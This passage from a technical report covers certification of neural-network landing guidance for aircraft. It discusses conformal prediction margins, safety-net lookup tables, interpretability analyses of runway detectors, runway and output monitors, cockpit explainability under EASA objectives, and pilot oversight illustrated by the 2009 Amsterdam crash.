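Successive images are not independent, however. If the errors in this example stayed the same for three seconds at a time, about as long as Daedalean's errors remained correlated, the average would still be 2.4 rejected images per approach, but they would come in bursts of about 90. Roughly one approach in 37 would have a burst, and the rest would have no false alarms.

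The filter can bridge a single rejected frame without raising an alarm. Requiring ten consecutive rejections before an alarm would remove nearly all independent false alarms and delay a real warning by only a third of a second, but it would do little to prevent false alarms from a three-second burst of false rejections. Real errors probably fall somewhere between independent errors and such bursts, so designers would need to measure the false-alarm rate on complete approaches rather than shuffled images.

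### Margins around the runway box

A different approach is to add a safety margin to the detector's output. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the box that determines the crop. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the crop passed to the second network may not include all four corners. Conformal prediction enlarges the box by an amount calculated from the detector's past errors.

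The method needs a calibration set of labelled images that the developers did not use for training. For each image, software measures how far the true runway extends beyond each side of the predicted box. Suppose there are 999 calibration images and the developers accept a 10% risk of cutting off part of the runway. They divide this risk equally among the four sides (a Bonferroni correction), allowing 2.5% for each. For each side, they sort the 999 measurements and use the 975th smallest as the margin. The enlarged box then has at least a 90% probability of containing the whole runway.

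This guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new image's error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so it exceeds the 975th with a probability of at most 2.5%. The errors don't have to be normally distributed, and the network doesn't have to be good, although a poor network gets wider margins.

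A landing can easily break this assumption. An image of an airport in fog isn't exchangeable with a calibration set from clear days, and neighbouring frames of one approach aren't exchangeable with frames from many different airports. Conformal prediction therefore gives the weakest assurance in unfamiliar conditions, where a monitor is most needed. The 90% is also an average over all images, so the box could contain the whole runway 99% of the time at midday and 60% at dusk.

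The guarantee covers only runways that the detector has found. If the detector misses the runway, there is no box to enlarge, and if it draws a box around a river, enlarging that box doesn't help.

Achieving a low risk also requires a lot of data. When the risk is divided among four sides, a total risk of α requires at least 4/α − 1 calibration images. For α = 10⁻⁵, that is about 400,000 images, and with this minimum number the margin would equal the largest error among them.

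Zouzou and colleagues compare margins of a fixed number of pixels with margins proportional to the box's size. A fixed margin of 10 pixels on each side enlarges a distant runway's box from 7 pixels to 27 but barely changes the box around a nearby runway. Proportional margins avoid this, but they don't grow when an image is blurred or dark.

Larger margins also leave fewer pixels for the runway after the software has resized the crop. Zouzou and colleagues therefore propose a score, conformal mean average precision, under which a detection is correct only if the enlarged box contains the whole runway and overlaps the true box closely enough. Daedalean triples the box. Conformal prediction would let engineers choose the margin from measured errors instead, which is an improvement even if the formal guarantee doesn't hold in every condition.

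### What the aircraft falls back on

Rejecting the guidance helps only if the aircraft can manage without it. The filter can extrapolate from the last good pose for a second or two. After that, the aircraft needs another source, such as satellite guidance or a pilot who can see the runway, or it has to go around. A go-around requires the least information, because the aircraft can climb away using its inertial sensors and altimeter without knowing exactly where the runway is. But an aircraft that is short of fuel or has a failing engine may not be able to go around.

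For some functions, conventional software can prevent the network's errors from having any effect. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studied this for collision avoidance, not landing guidance, using two simplified open-source systems called HCAS and VCAS. HCAS advises the pilot on turns, and VCAS on climbs and descents, based on the positions and movements of the two aircraft. Both are modelled on ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system that looks up its advice in a very large table. Even a heavily reduced version of one such table takes up more than 2 GB, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB of memory.

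A neural network can store nearly the same information as a lookup table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong. Developers can find all the errors by running the network on every entry in the table. They then store the correct answers for the entries it got wrong in a much smaller table, called the safety net. In flight, software first looks in the safety net and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

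In the best designs, the network had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units and gave the right answer for at least 97% of the entries. The complete system matched the original table for every entry and was nearly 1,000 times smaller than the table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS.

The match holds at the points in the table, but real aircraft also fly between them. An earlier study of the same idea used formal verification to cover the regions between points, but with a coarser division and fixed speeds. HCAS also assumes constant speeds, and the tables for the full ACAS X systems are up to 10,000 times larger, so the size savings might differ for those systems.

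The method works because the table contains the right answer for every listed situation, but no such table can exist for runway images. A crop of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour channels has 49,152 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible crops has more than 118,000 digits. Nobody could list the correct runway corners for all of them, and the network would be unnecessary if a simple program could calculate the corners.

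A safety net is more realistic for decisions made after the image has been processed. Whether to continue an approach depends on a few quantities, such as height, speed, deviation from the path and the validity of each source. Engineers could divide these quantities into reasonable steps and write rules for every combination, without any learned component. Such rules could prevent a sudden jump in the guidance from causing a steep turn close to the ground, but they could not detect guidance that was steady and plausible but 20 m too low.

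## Examining what the network relies on

Training favours any pattern that reduces a network's error on the training images, including spurious cues, which are patterns that have nothing to do with runways. A network that relies on a spurious cue can do well in testing if the test images contain the same cue, and then fail at an airport without it. Developers and certifiers can't detect this from error counts alone, so they also want to know which features of the image produce the answer.

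Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports an example from the two organisations' joint work. A network trained to detect aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter because its training images had included the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. Knowing the cause suggests a remedy that a count of false alarms would not, such as training on more types of helicopter.

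The look of a simulator is an obvious candidate for a spurious cue in landing guidance, and it probably misled the LARD 2.0 detector trained only on X-Plane images.

Balduzzi and colleagues list several features outside the runway that could legitimately help a network measure the runway's outline. The horizon often spans the whole crop, and other lines parallel to the runway share its vanishing point. The precision approach path indicator (PAPI), a row of lights beside the runway, shows pilots whether they are too high or too low. A network that relied on the PAPI would have trouble at a runway without one. Engineers therefore have to check whether each cue is present and means the same thing throughout the operational design domain (ODD). If the network needed particular runway markings, they could retrain it or exclude runways without those markings from the ODD.

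### Blurring parts of the image

Balduzzi and colleagues looked for such cues with saliency analysis, which measures how much each part of an image affects the output. They blurred an 8-by-8-pixel square in the 128-by-128 crop, ran the network and calculated the aircraft's pose. The difference from the pose for the original crop showed how much that square mattered. They repeated this with the square in other positions and drew the results as heat maps, one each for glide slope deviation, lateral deviation, distance and altitude.

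The published maps show four moments from one approach to each of three runways, at Brno in the Czech Republic, Buochs in Switzerland and an airfield in Florida. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network was most sensitive to the runway, especially its corners and lines, and to the horizon, but not to other areas. However, they report that in the Buochs maps the corners mattered less and the surroundings mattered more as the aircraft came closer, particularly for glide slope, distance and altitude, which doesn't quite fit their conclusion.

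The team also blurred larger regions and tracked the errors through each approach. If the network used only the runway, blurring the runway should increase the errors about as much as blurring the whole image, and blurring the background should have little effect. The results mostly matched this expectation, but the team marked some periods for further examination. These were 8 seconds of the glide slope results at Brno, two periods totalling 25 seconds at Buochs, and the first 20 of the 58 seconds shown for Florida, when the runway is smallest in the camera's view.

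A bright area on a heat map may mean that the network uses that area, or that it reacts badly to an image unlike its training images. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred the squares instead of blacking them out to reduce the second effect, but they acknowledge that even a blurred image is not strictly like the training data.

A dark area is also ambiguous. Blurring a patch of clear sky hardly changes it, so the map would show little effect even if the network relied on the sky's colour. If two cues carry the same information, blurring one may not affect the output because the network can still use the other.

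A heat map also shows which parts of an image the network is sensitive to, but not what it has learned about them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of methods for explaining convolutional networks, a common type of image network. These methods typically interpret the input image without directly analysing the network's internal features.

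In Daedalean's results, the maps centred on the runway even though the network had memorised aspects of its training runways and did much worse on unseen ones. A network would depend on the runway's pixels whether it had memorised one runway's paintwork or learned the geometry of runways. The published maps also leave out the unseen runways, where a spurious cue would be easiest to expose.

### Content and style

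Valentin and colleagues examined the network's internal features directly, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They accept that nobody can yet explain every decision of a large network, so they propose a minimum condition. The network's features should separate into content, such as runway edges and markings, and style, such as haze, lighting and the colours of a particular simulator. Its predictions should rely mostly on content.

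The team chose a vision transformer because its features stay tied to places in the image. The transformer divides a 224-by-224 crop into 256 patches, each 14 pixels square. Its layers repeatedly combine information from different patches and produce a list of 384 numbers for each one. The team started with DINOv2-S, which already had general training on images, and trained it further on four of the five LARD 2.0 image sources.

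The output stage, or head, finds the runway's four corners with soft-argmax, the weighted averaging that the team's 2025 networks also used. For each corner, it scores each of the 256 patches with a weighted sum of the patch's 384 numbers, and the scores determine each patch's share in the average.

The head has only 1,536 weights, too few to do much of the computation itself. Whatever the network has learned about runways must therefore be in the patch features, the part the team analysed.

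About 64% of the images came from airports with parallel runways, where the image alone did not indicate which runway the network should measure. The team marked the runway by painting a small coloured square in the top-left corner of the image: red for left, blue for right and green for centre. They left the patch containing the square out of the analysis so that no component would represent it. However, a transformer can pass the square's information to other patches, so this doesn't necessarily remove the square's influence.

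The median test image had an average corner error of 1.9 pixels, which Valentin and colleagues consider typically good enough for calculating a pose. The margin is thin, because they warn that errors above two pixels can shift the pose by hundreds of metres. The mean error was 4.4 pixels, which they attribute to images where the runway was heavily hidden or partly outside the frame.

### Splitting the features into 512 components

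A single one of the 384 numbers rarely has a clear meaning. According to the theory the team relies on, a concept such as "runway edge" corresponds instead to a direction, a particular pattern across all 384 numbers. The team used sparse dictionary learning to find 512 such directions d₁ … d₅₁₂, so that a few of them could approximately reproduce the list of numbers z for any patch:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂, with at most eight of the x values not zero

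The K-SVD algorithm alternates between choosing up to eight fixed directions for each patch and adjusting the directions to reduce the remaining error. The fitted components reproduced more than 90% of the variation in a sample not used for fitting. That figure applies to the patches that mattered most for locating the corners, because the team fitted the components mainly to the top four patches in each image.

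To label each component as "content" or "style", the team calculated how often it was active in each of the four image sources and divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean. A component active in 2.0%, 2.2%, 1.8% and 2.0% of patches scores 0.07, while one active in 6%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 1% scores 1.16. The team labelled components that scored below the median "content" and the rest "style".

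They then displayed the patches where four content and four style components were most active. The content examples showed threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, while the style ones showed rendering artefacts and ground textures. These results are encouraging, but the team describes the selection as "slightly curated", and the eight components make up less than 2% of the total.

Finally, they estimated how much the head relies on each component:

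reliance on component j = ‖W dⱼ‖ × average of |xⱼ|

The first factor measures how strongly the head's weights, W, respond to the component. The second measures how often and how strongly the component is active. Content components accounted for 82% of the total.

### What the 82% measures

Splitting at the median labels the less variable half of the components as content, even if every component responds to a simulator's quirks. The label also measures stability across sources, which isn't the same as relevance to the runway. Valentin and colleagues note that if all four sources have clear skies, a component that responds to clear sky will be labelled content. This problem arises in LARD 2.0, which contains only clear-weather scenes.

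The comparison with a second network is more damaging. The team trained the same architecture for twice as long, starting from random weights and without the general image training.

| | With general training | From random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, training images | 1.3 pixels | 1.5 pixels |
| Median error, test images | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
| Mean error, test images | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
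| Reliance on content | 82% | 80% |

The two networks did almost equally well on the training images, but the second was much worse on the test images. Reliance on spurious cues should produce such a gap, yet the two networks' content shares differ by less than the variation between training runs. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot explain the difference in accuracy. Both networks may use the right features, but one may measure them less precisely. Even if they do, a high content share would not show that a network will do well on new runways.

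It's also unclear what share to expect by chance. Half the components count as content, but the reliance score gives more weight to components that are active often. If those also tend to have steadier rates across the four sources, even a head with random weights could score well above 50%. The team doesn't report a comparison with such a head.

A component can even get a high score without affecting the output. If it is equally strong in every patch, it adds the same amount to all 256 scores for a corner, so the shares stay the same and the corner doesn't move. The component would still count as content and raise the 82%, because its activation rate is identical in every source.

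A better test would remove a component from the features, rerun the head and measure how far the corners move. Valentin and colleagues leave this for future work. They also say their results cover a single task and architecture, and that certification would require checking whether the analysis stays stable when the network is retrained.

### A monitor based on 34 components

The team also used the components to build a monitor. An image can lie within the ODD and produce a confident output even though the network has not found the features it normally relies on. Valentin and colleagues call such an image "out of model scope". Their monitor checks for it in three steps:

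1. It averages the patch features, giving more weight to patches that the head uses to locate the corners.
2. It expresses the result with at most eight of the 512 components and records each component as active (a = 1) or inactive (a = 0).
3. It calculates the probability that the image is in scope:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ)))

The constant b cannot be positive, so with no evidence the monitor leans towards rejection. The weights β cannot be negative, so each active component can only make acceptance more likely. A penalty on the weights removed most components, leaving 34 at the setting the team highlights. About 78% of these were content components.

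The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it has a 96% chance of scoring a randomly chosen in-scope image higher than a randomly chosen out-of-scope one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 can still accept many out-of-scope images. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that rejected 1% of in-scope images would accept about 44% of out-of-scope ones, and a threshold that rejected 5% would accept about 20%.

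The test was also easy. The team made the out-of-scope images by cropping the same pictures so that all four corners of the runway were outside the frame. The monitor therefore mostly had to distinguish runways from their surroundings. In an aircraft, the monitor receives only crops that a detector has already classified as containing a runway, so the false detections look much more like runways, as with Daedalean's river with two bridges. A parallel runway would be harder still, because it has real edges and threshold markings that would activate the same components.

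The team selected the 512 components using the same test images from which it later made the monitor's examples. It kept 30% of the examples out of the monitor's training, but the images behind them had already been used to select the components. Testing on different runways would give a fairer result.

Valentin and colleagues do not report whether the monitor catches large corner errors, which is what a landing system most needs it to do. Dario and colleagues found that a monitor can reject unusual images yet be little better than chance at rejecting wrong answers. The test set's long tail of large errors would be a good place to check the first monitor for the same weakness.

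Valentin and colleagues argue that their monitor has an advantage over statistical detectors because it can report which content components are missing. Engineers could use that list to investigate a rejected image, but they would need to interpret it carefully because at most eight of the 34 components can be active at once, so at least 26 are missing from every good image too.

### Using the evidence in certification

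EASA's concept paper on level 1 and 2 applications separates explanations used in development and post-flight analysis from those given to the crew during operation. Valentin and colleagues relate their work to the paper's objectives EXP-05 for monitoring the input, EXP-06 and EXP-07 for monitoring the output, and HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05 for the system's "situation representation", which they take to mean the network's internal features. They offer their analysis and monitor as evidence for the three HF objectives.

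This is the team's interpretation, and EASA may want something different. The HF objectives concern human factors. A situation representation that helps a crew work with the system might consist of facts such as which runway it has selected and how high the aircraft is, which a list of active components would not provide.

These methods are better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. An assessor has good reason to send a network back if a heat map shows it using a neighbouring runway, but learns much less from a map that shows nothing suspicious, because a cue can affect the output without appearing on the map. The same applies to components. In an afternoon, an engineer could look at examples of all 34 that the monitor uses and ask why seven or eight of them are style components.

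An assessor can also test for dependence on style without looking inside the network. They could run it on matching LARD 2.0 crops from different generators and compare its corner errors, which would show, in pixels, how much the rendering affects its answer. The fifth source, Flight Simulator, would be particularly useful because Valentin and colleagues did not train on it, and real photographs would be an even stronger test.

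The results could then become part of a structured safety argument. Paul and colleagues build theirs on the three Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to show compliance for software that existing standards don't suit. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what the users need, correctness means that the product behaves as specified, and innocuity means that anything in the product that the specification doesn't require does no unacceptable harm. Evidence about spurious cues fits best under innocuity. If 18% of the head's reliance is on style, the applicant would have to show that this reliance cannot cause dangerous guidance, for instance by changing the haze or colours in an image and measuring how far the corners move.

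Developers have to repeat this analysis, like a formal proof, whenever they retrain the network. They would not have to repeat it for changes in service, because EASA's first proposed rules exclude continuous learning in safety-related systems, as the agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

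## What the crew is shown

A pilot on final approach has only a second or two to read a display, while an engineer can spend days finding out why a network misplaced a runway corner. At 110 knots on a three-degree path, an aircraft travels about 110 m and descends about 20 feet in two seconds.

The engineer and the pilot also need different information. The engineer wants to know what caused the error in order to retrain the network or restrict its use. The pilot can do neither, and has to decide whether to keep following the guidance, land by eye or go around, which a heat map doesn't help with.

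Telling the pilot why guidance was lost helps if the cause changes what the pilot should do. Suppose the deviation needles disappear at 400 feet. If the camera lost the runway during a sharp turn, the guidance will probably return within seconds. If the aircraft is too high for the system, the pilot may be able to correct the path. If the camera and GPS disagree, waiting won't help, and the pilot should trust neither without seeing the runway. Three short messages would be enough to tell these cases apart.

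The message also has to come early enough for the crew to decide whether to go around. Experiments with pilots suggest that making this decision at 300 feet instead of 500 might be acceptable, although wind and visibility could require different limits. The aircraft described above reaches 300 feet about half a minute before touchdown.

### EASA's objectives for explanations in flight

EASA calls this kind of information operational explainability and treats it separately from the explanations that developers and investigators use. The separation is useful because, as Cima and colleagues note, different groups give "explainability" and "interpretability" different and sometimes conflicting meanings.

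In its September 2026 paper, EASA says that an explanation should fit the safety and operational context. For landing guidance, this implies that the amount of detail should change during the flight. In cruise, a pilot has time to compare several detected runways and their confidence scores, but at 300 feet the pilot needs to know only whether the guidance is usable. EASA also says that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, which implies that an applicant cannot count the pilot as a safeguard without showing that the pilot can recognise an error.

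In EASA's 2024 guidance, the objectives most directly relevant to warnings are EXP-05, which covers monitoring the input, and EXP-06 and EXP-07, which cover monitoring the output. The table applies them to landing guidance. The example messages are not EASA's wording.

| What the monitor finds | Objective | Possible message | Pilot's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach steeper than the system allows | EXP-05 | "Too steep", needles removed | Correct the path or go around |
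| Image too dark | EXP-05 | "Camera image poor", needles removed | Land by eye or go around |
| Stated uncertainty too large | EXP-06, EXP-07 | "Low confidence", needles removed | Land by eye or go around |
| Corners inconsistent with the runway's shape | EXP-06, EXP-07 | "Guidance unreliable", needles removed | Land by eye or go around |

The pilot has the same options after any of the last three messages, so a cockpit display could reasonably show them as one message and record the details for maintenance staff.

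The November 2025 proposal covers explainability but would not by itself make explainability requirements binding. According to *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), a notice from the Czech civil aviation authority, the proposal contains detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA issues such material itself, as non-binding "soft law". An acceptable means of compliance describes one way to meet a requirement, and an applicant can propose another, so EASA need not prescribe a particular display. Halldale lists explainability and human oversight among the proposal's subjects and reports that the second proposal will link the framework to existing aviation regulations.

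At level 3, the user may be somewhere else during the operation, or there may be no user, according to the draft concept paper of June 2026 (EASA, 2026). A remote supervisor would receive every warning over a data link, with some delay. With no user, nobody would read an explanation in flight, and the aircraft itself would have to respond to low confidence, most simply by going around.

None of this settles what a good explanation looks like. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability*, a 2025 paper on air traffic control, offers a way to structure the information but leaves the visual presentation to the designer.

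### The display flown in 2021

The display on the Florida flights was a development tool that engineers had built to monitor the system. Balduzzi and colleagues excluded symbols and human-machine interaction from their project, so the display is weak evidence of what a certified cockpit would contain.

Most of the screen showed the camera image. A box marked the region where the system had found a runway, and blue lines traced the runway's edges. The deviation indicators were at the top left, with the aircraft's relative position below them. The bottom left showed an enlarged crop of the runway with its outline. The display also gave the aircraft's attitude and course.

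In the design for pilot assistance, the display highlights every suitable runway and the pilot selects one. Guidance then continues until the aircraft leaves the operating limits. After the trouble with parallel runways at Vero Beach, Balduzzi and colleagues wrote that a production version would ask the pilot to confirm the target.

During the test flights, FAA staff checked whether the box and lines fitted the runway, how far away the system detected it, and whether the lines jittered or disappeared. They also judged whether the deviations looked reasonable and matched those on an Avidyne cockpit display. That display could read the vision system's output from the aircraft's data bus, and if it was showing that output, a match with the tablet showed only that the data had arrived intact. The observers were free to watch the screen because somebody else was flying, so their success in following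 the outline doesn't show that the pilot could have followed it too.

The system calculated an uncertainty and a validity flag for its guidance, but the project did not settle how to show them to the pilot. Suppose the needle is centred on a scale that ends at 0.7 degrees, and the stated standard deviation is 0.2 degrees. If the errors are normally distributed, about 95% are within 0.4 degrees, which is more than halfway to the end of the scale. A needle alone would look the same if the standard deviation were 0.02 degrees. A shaded band around the needle would show the difference at a glance.

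The accuracy of the uncertainty band would depend on the network's calibration. Daedalean's networks overestimated their uncertainty, so their bands would have been too wide, and pilots might have learned to ignore them. A wrong runway width in the database wouldn't widen the band.

A validity flag is quicker to read, but an absent warning can mean either that the guidance is sound or that the monitor has failed. Balduzzi and colleagues rated an unnoticed loss of monitoring as major, partly because the crew would discover it only by looking outside or checking other instruments. The display should therefore show that the monitor is running.

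The design also includes a function that signals when to abandon a landing. It uses the aircraft's last known position, because losing guidance for a few seconds matters more when the aircraft is close to the runway. In EASA's terms this signal is a recommendation, so it goes beyond the level 1A display that the agency used as its example.

### Can a pilot check the outline?

Balduzzi and colleagues claim that if the outline looks correct and the database is right, the pose must be correct, however the network produced the outline. They reason that the same six measurements define both the outline and, together with the runway's width, the pose, so exact measurements give an exact pose. The pilot would not need to understand neural networks to compare the blue outline with the runway.

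But an outline can look right without being exact. A runway 45 m wide, seen from 2 nautical miles with the LARD 2.0 camera, spans about 11 pixels, and a one-pixel error in its width changes the calculated distance by roughly 340 m. On a screen 20 cm wide, held 60 cm from the eye, one pixel is 0.2 mm across, or about one arcminute, which is roughly the smallest detail a person with normal eyesight can resolve. The blue line would also cover the edge the pilot was trying to compare it with.

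Daedalean's enlarged crop makes the check easier. The runway fills about a third of the crop, or some 43 of its 128 pixels, so a one-pixel error is about 2% of the runway's width. At 2 nautical miles, that corresponds to a distance error of about 90 m. If the crop were 5 cm wide on the screen, a pilot could probably see a one-pixel error by studying it, but might miss it at a glance. Enlarging the picture can't restore an edge that the camera didn't record clearly.

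The network was typically off by about 17 pixels when locating the threshold of an unseen runway. If these are pixels of the cropped image, an error of that size would have been plainly visible. The much smaller errors on familiar runways would have been harder to notice.

Balduzzi and colleagues' sensitivity analysis also qualifies their claim. They calculated how small errors in each of the six measurements would change the distance, altitude and deviations for a runway 30 m wide. Most combinations were robust. For an aircraft aligned with the runway and less than 1 km away, distance, altitude and glide slope were very robust. The exceptions included distance at low altitude and medium range, and altitude when the aircraft was far away and high. Each was sensitive to one of the angles that describe the outline.

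The analysis probably understates the problem at long range. It stops at 3 km, although guidance can begin at 3.7 km. The plots cap position sensitivities at 200 m, so they don't show how large the worst ones are. The analysis also assumes that the aircraft always points parallel to the runway.

The pilot also cannot check the claim's condition about the database by looking at the outline, because the software draws the lines from image measurements without using the runway's width. At Vero Beach, the lines could have fitted the runway perfectly while the calculated distance and height were both too small. Faults in the processing after the image measurements could also stay hidden, because the deviations come from a filtered pose and the outline does not. Drawing the outline from that pose would expose many of those faults but hardly any width errors, because the drawing would use the same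 wrong width.

Poor visibility makes it hard for the pilot to compare the blue lines with the runway. Daedalean's limits require visibility of at least 4 km, so an observer can discern a large object such as a runway at that distance. In haze, discerning a runway is easier than judging whether a line follows its edge. When guidance starts at 3.7 km in the worst permitted visibility, the pilot may see little more than a pale patch under the lines.

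Darkness caused a similar problem in Florida, where the camera image was darker than the view from the cockpit. A pilot could look through the windscreen instead, but would have to remember the outline's position while looking from one view to the other. That would be enough to notice that the outline was on the wrong runway, but not that it was off by a few pixels.

The outline is still worth showing, because a pilot could see at once if it surrounded a river, a taxiway or the neighbouring runway, and would then have good reason to reject the guidance. But an outline that looks right mainly rules out gross errors.

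### Experiments with pilots

No published experiment seems to have tested how pilots respond to explanations or confidence displays for camera-based landing guidance. The closest work concerns unstable approaches, in which the aircraft's speed, descent or alignment is outside accepted limits near the ground. In a simulation exercise, the research project SafeTEAM included a model that predicts unstable approaches. The project reports the model's results separately from the flight data, which is sensible because accurate predictions would help only if they changed how pilots flew.

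More of the research concerns diversions, in which a crew chooses another airport. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two kinds of support. In the first, the system suggests an airport and helps the pilots evaluate the suggestion, so they reason backwards from an answer. In the second, called continuous support, the system helps them throughout the decision, from the facts and options to the risks and benefits. In their comments, the pilots preferred help gathering information quickly to being given recommendations.

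A crew choosing an airport has much more time than a pilot at 300 feet, so continuous support would not transfer directly to landing, though the preference for information might. A display that shows the selected runway, the deviation and its uncertainty lets the pilot form a judgement before a warning appears, whereas one that shows only "continue" or "go around" gives the pilot nothing to compare the advice with.

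Other research on diversions found that pilots would not trust a decision tool blindly, but also rejected deliberately adjusting their trust at the moment of decision. This counts against a display that requires the pilot to interpret a confidence of 83% on short final. Instead, pilots could learn beforehand what the system does badly, and the display could remove guidance when confidence falls below a fixed limit.

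Developers are building explanations into cockpit tools. One such tool is FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in an EASA competition, which AVweb described as organising information and identifying uncertainty for the crew. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the crew will be able to trace its reasoning. That is the product's aim, but it isn't evidence that crews make better decisions with it.

One experiment tested explanations directly by giving twelve commercial pilots simulated recommendations from an automated emergency landing planner, with different amounts of explanation. The pilots' trust depended on how much explanation they received. The sample was small and the simulation simple. Trust is also a poor measure of success because it helps only when the advice is right, and fuller explanations may make pilots trust wrong advice more too.

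In another experiment, 23 pilots faced scenarios based on real accidents. The control group could consult a spoken assistant built on a large language model and an extensive collection of aviation documents, and its wrong advice led directly to two simulated crashes. Almost all the pilots who used another assistant, designed to recognise developing accidents and speak up, survived. The two assistants differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, but access to reference material did not make the first one safe.

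Research on air traffic controllers has also examined heat-map explanations, measuring workload, acceptance and intention to use the system. A controller could score well on all three and still accept wrong advice.

The runway outline could mislead a pilot in a similar way, because it looks equally crisp whether the network is right or slightly wrong. Researchers could test this by having pilots fly simulated approaches with and without the outline, and inserting errors into some of the approaches, such as a runway width 5% too small or guidance 20 m too low. They would count the errors the pilots caught and the sound approaches they abandoned.

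By the earlier calculation, the limits for the lightest aeroplanes mean that the pilot can miss at most one in a hundred of the errors that get past the monitor. By the rule of three, the experiment would need about 300 inserted errors, all of them caught, to support that figure. Thirty pilots could face ten errors each, but after the first few they would be watching for the next one, unlike a pilot on an ordinary flight.

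## The pilot as overseer

To oversee landing guidance, the pilot has to follow what the guidance is doing, compare it with another source of information, recognise a difference as an error, decide what to do, and do it in time. The aircraft keeps following the wrong guidance until the pilot has acted, so noticing an error does not protect the aircraft if there is too little time left to act.

The work also depends on how the guidance reaches the controls.

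| Arrangement | How an error reaches the aircraft | How the pilot stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a display | Through the pilot's hands | Stop following the needles |
| Guidance coupled to the autopilot | Directly | Disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand, or go around |
| No pilot able to act | Directly | Only the aircraft's own monitors can stop it |

A pilot flying a visual approach by hand looks at the runway to steer, and so continually compares the guidance with the view outside. When the autopilot is coupled, it keeps the needles centred whether the guidance is right or wrong.

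Balduzzi and colleagues rated wrong guidance without a warning as major if a pilot reads it on a display and catastrophic if there is no pilot. Their hazard tables don't cover a pilot monitoring a coupled autopilot, which seems a likely way to use such a system. The rating in that case depends on how often the pilot would intervene in time. On an airliner, that could decide whether the guidance needs assurance level C, which regulators may accept for a neural network, or level A, which they currently won't.

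The pilot also needs an independent source for the comparison, and there may be few. The concept of operations for Daedalean's system assumes that the runway has neither an ILS nor PAPI lights. The pilot then has only the view outside, the altimeter and, if it is working, GPS. The correct height depends on the distance to the runway, so the altimeter helps only if the pilot also knows that distance. If the distance comes from the camera, the check partly relies on the system being checked. At 6,000 m, a one-pixel error in a LARD 2.0 image can shorten the calculated distance by 800 m, which lowers the expected height on a three-degree path by about 40 m (140 feet).

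### Amsterdam, 2009

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800, flight TK1951, stalled on approach to Amsterdam and hit a field about 1.5 km short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The ILS guidance was sound and the autopilot followed it correctly, but the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was using a false height reading.

The main account of the crash is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). During the approach, the left-hand radio altimeter read minus 8 feet, with no failure warning. The autothrottle took its height from that altimeter, switched to the mode it normally uses just before touchdown, and reduced thrust to idle. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked, and kept the aircraft on the glide slope by raising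 the nose as the speed fell.

At first the crew wanted idle power, because air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway above the glide slope and it had to descend and slow down at the same time. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Board, Dekker (2009) calculates that the automation behaved as the crew expected for about 70 seconds. The speed then dropped below the selected 144 knots and kept falling.

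The crew had several indications of the problem. The captain's display showed a height of minus 8 feet, and both main displays showed the autothrottle's mode, "RETARD". The airspeed was visible throughout, and at 126 knots the frame around it changed colour and began to flash. The artificial horizon showed the nose too high. The pilots were completing the landing checklist, and nothing on the voice recorder suggests that any of them noticed the falling speed.

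*Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) gives the Board's timeline. The speed fell below 144 knots at 10:25:23, at a height of 750 feet. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at 10:25:47, at 460 feet. The first officer immediately pushed the thrust levers a little over halfway forward, but stopped when the captain said he was taking control. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back. The captain moved them fully forward about nine seconds after the warning, by which time the aircraft had stalled with about 350 feet left.

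The Board concluded that the crew failed to monitor speed and pitch and then carried out the stall recovery incorrectly. It also noted that the crew should have gone around at 1,000 feet because the landing checklist was incomplete. Dekker, the Board's human-factors expert, focuses instead on the difficulty of the monitoring task, arguing that the crew was asked to spot things that did not happen: the aircraft did not stop slowing down, and the autothrottle did not change mode. He writes that people find such non-events very hard to notice, especially when the system has so far behaved as expected.

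The crew had noticed the faulty altimeter, but they were using the right-hand autopilot and could not have learned from Boeing's pilot manuals or training that the autothrottle still depended on the left altimeter. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737, and Dekker found that the airline's training at least matched the industry standard. The two accounts are compatible, since the Board describes what this crew failed to do and Dekker explains why another competent crew might fail in the same way. Dekker's explanation is more useful for a hazard assessment, which has to predict how future crews will behave.

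After the accident, the Board learned of four similar incidents in which other crews caught the fault, disconnected the autothrottle and landed without further trouble.

### Munich, 2011

On 3 November 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 ran off the runway at Munich after an automatic landing. None of the 147 passengers and 15 crew were hurt. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU, 2018) traced the cause to a regional jet taking off ahead, which had distorted the localiser signal.

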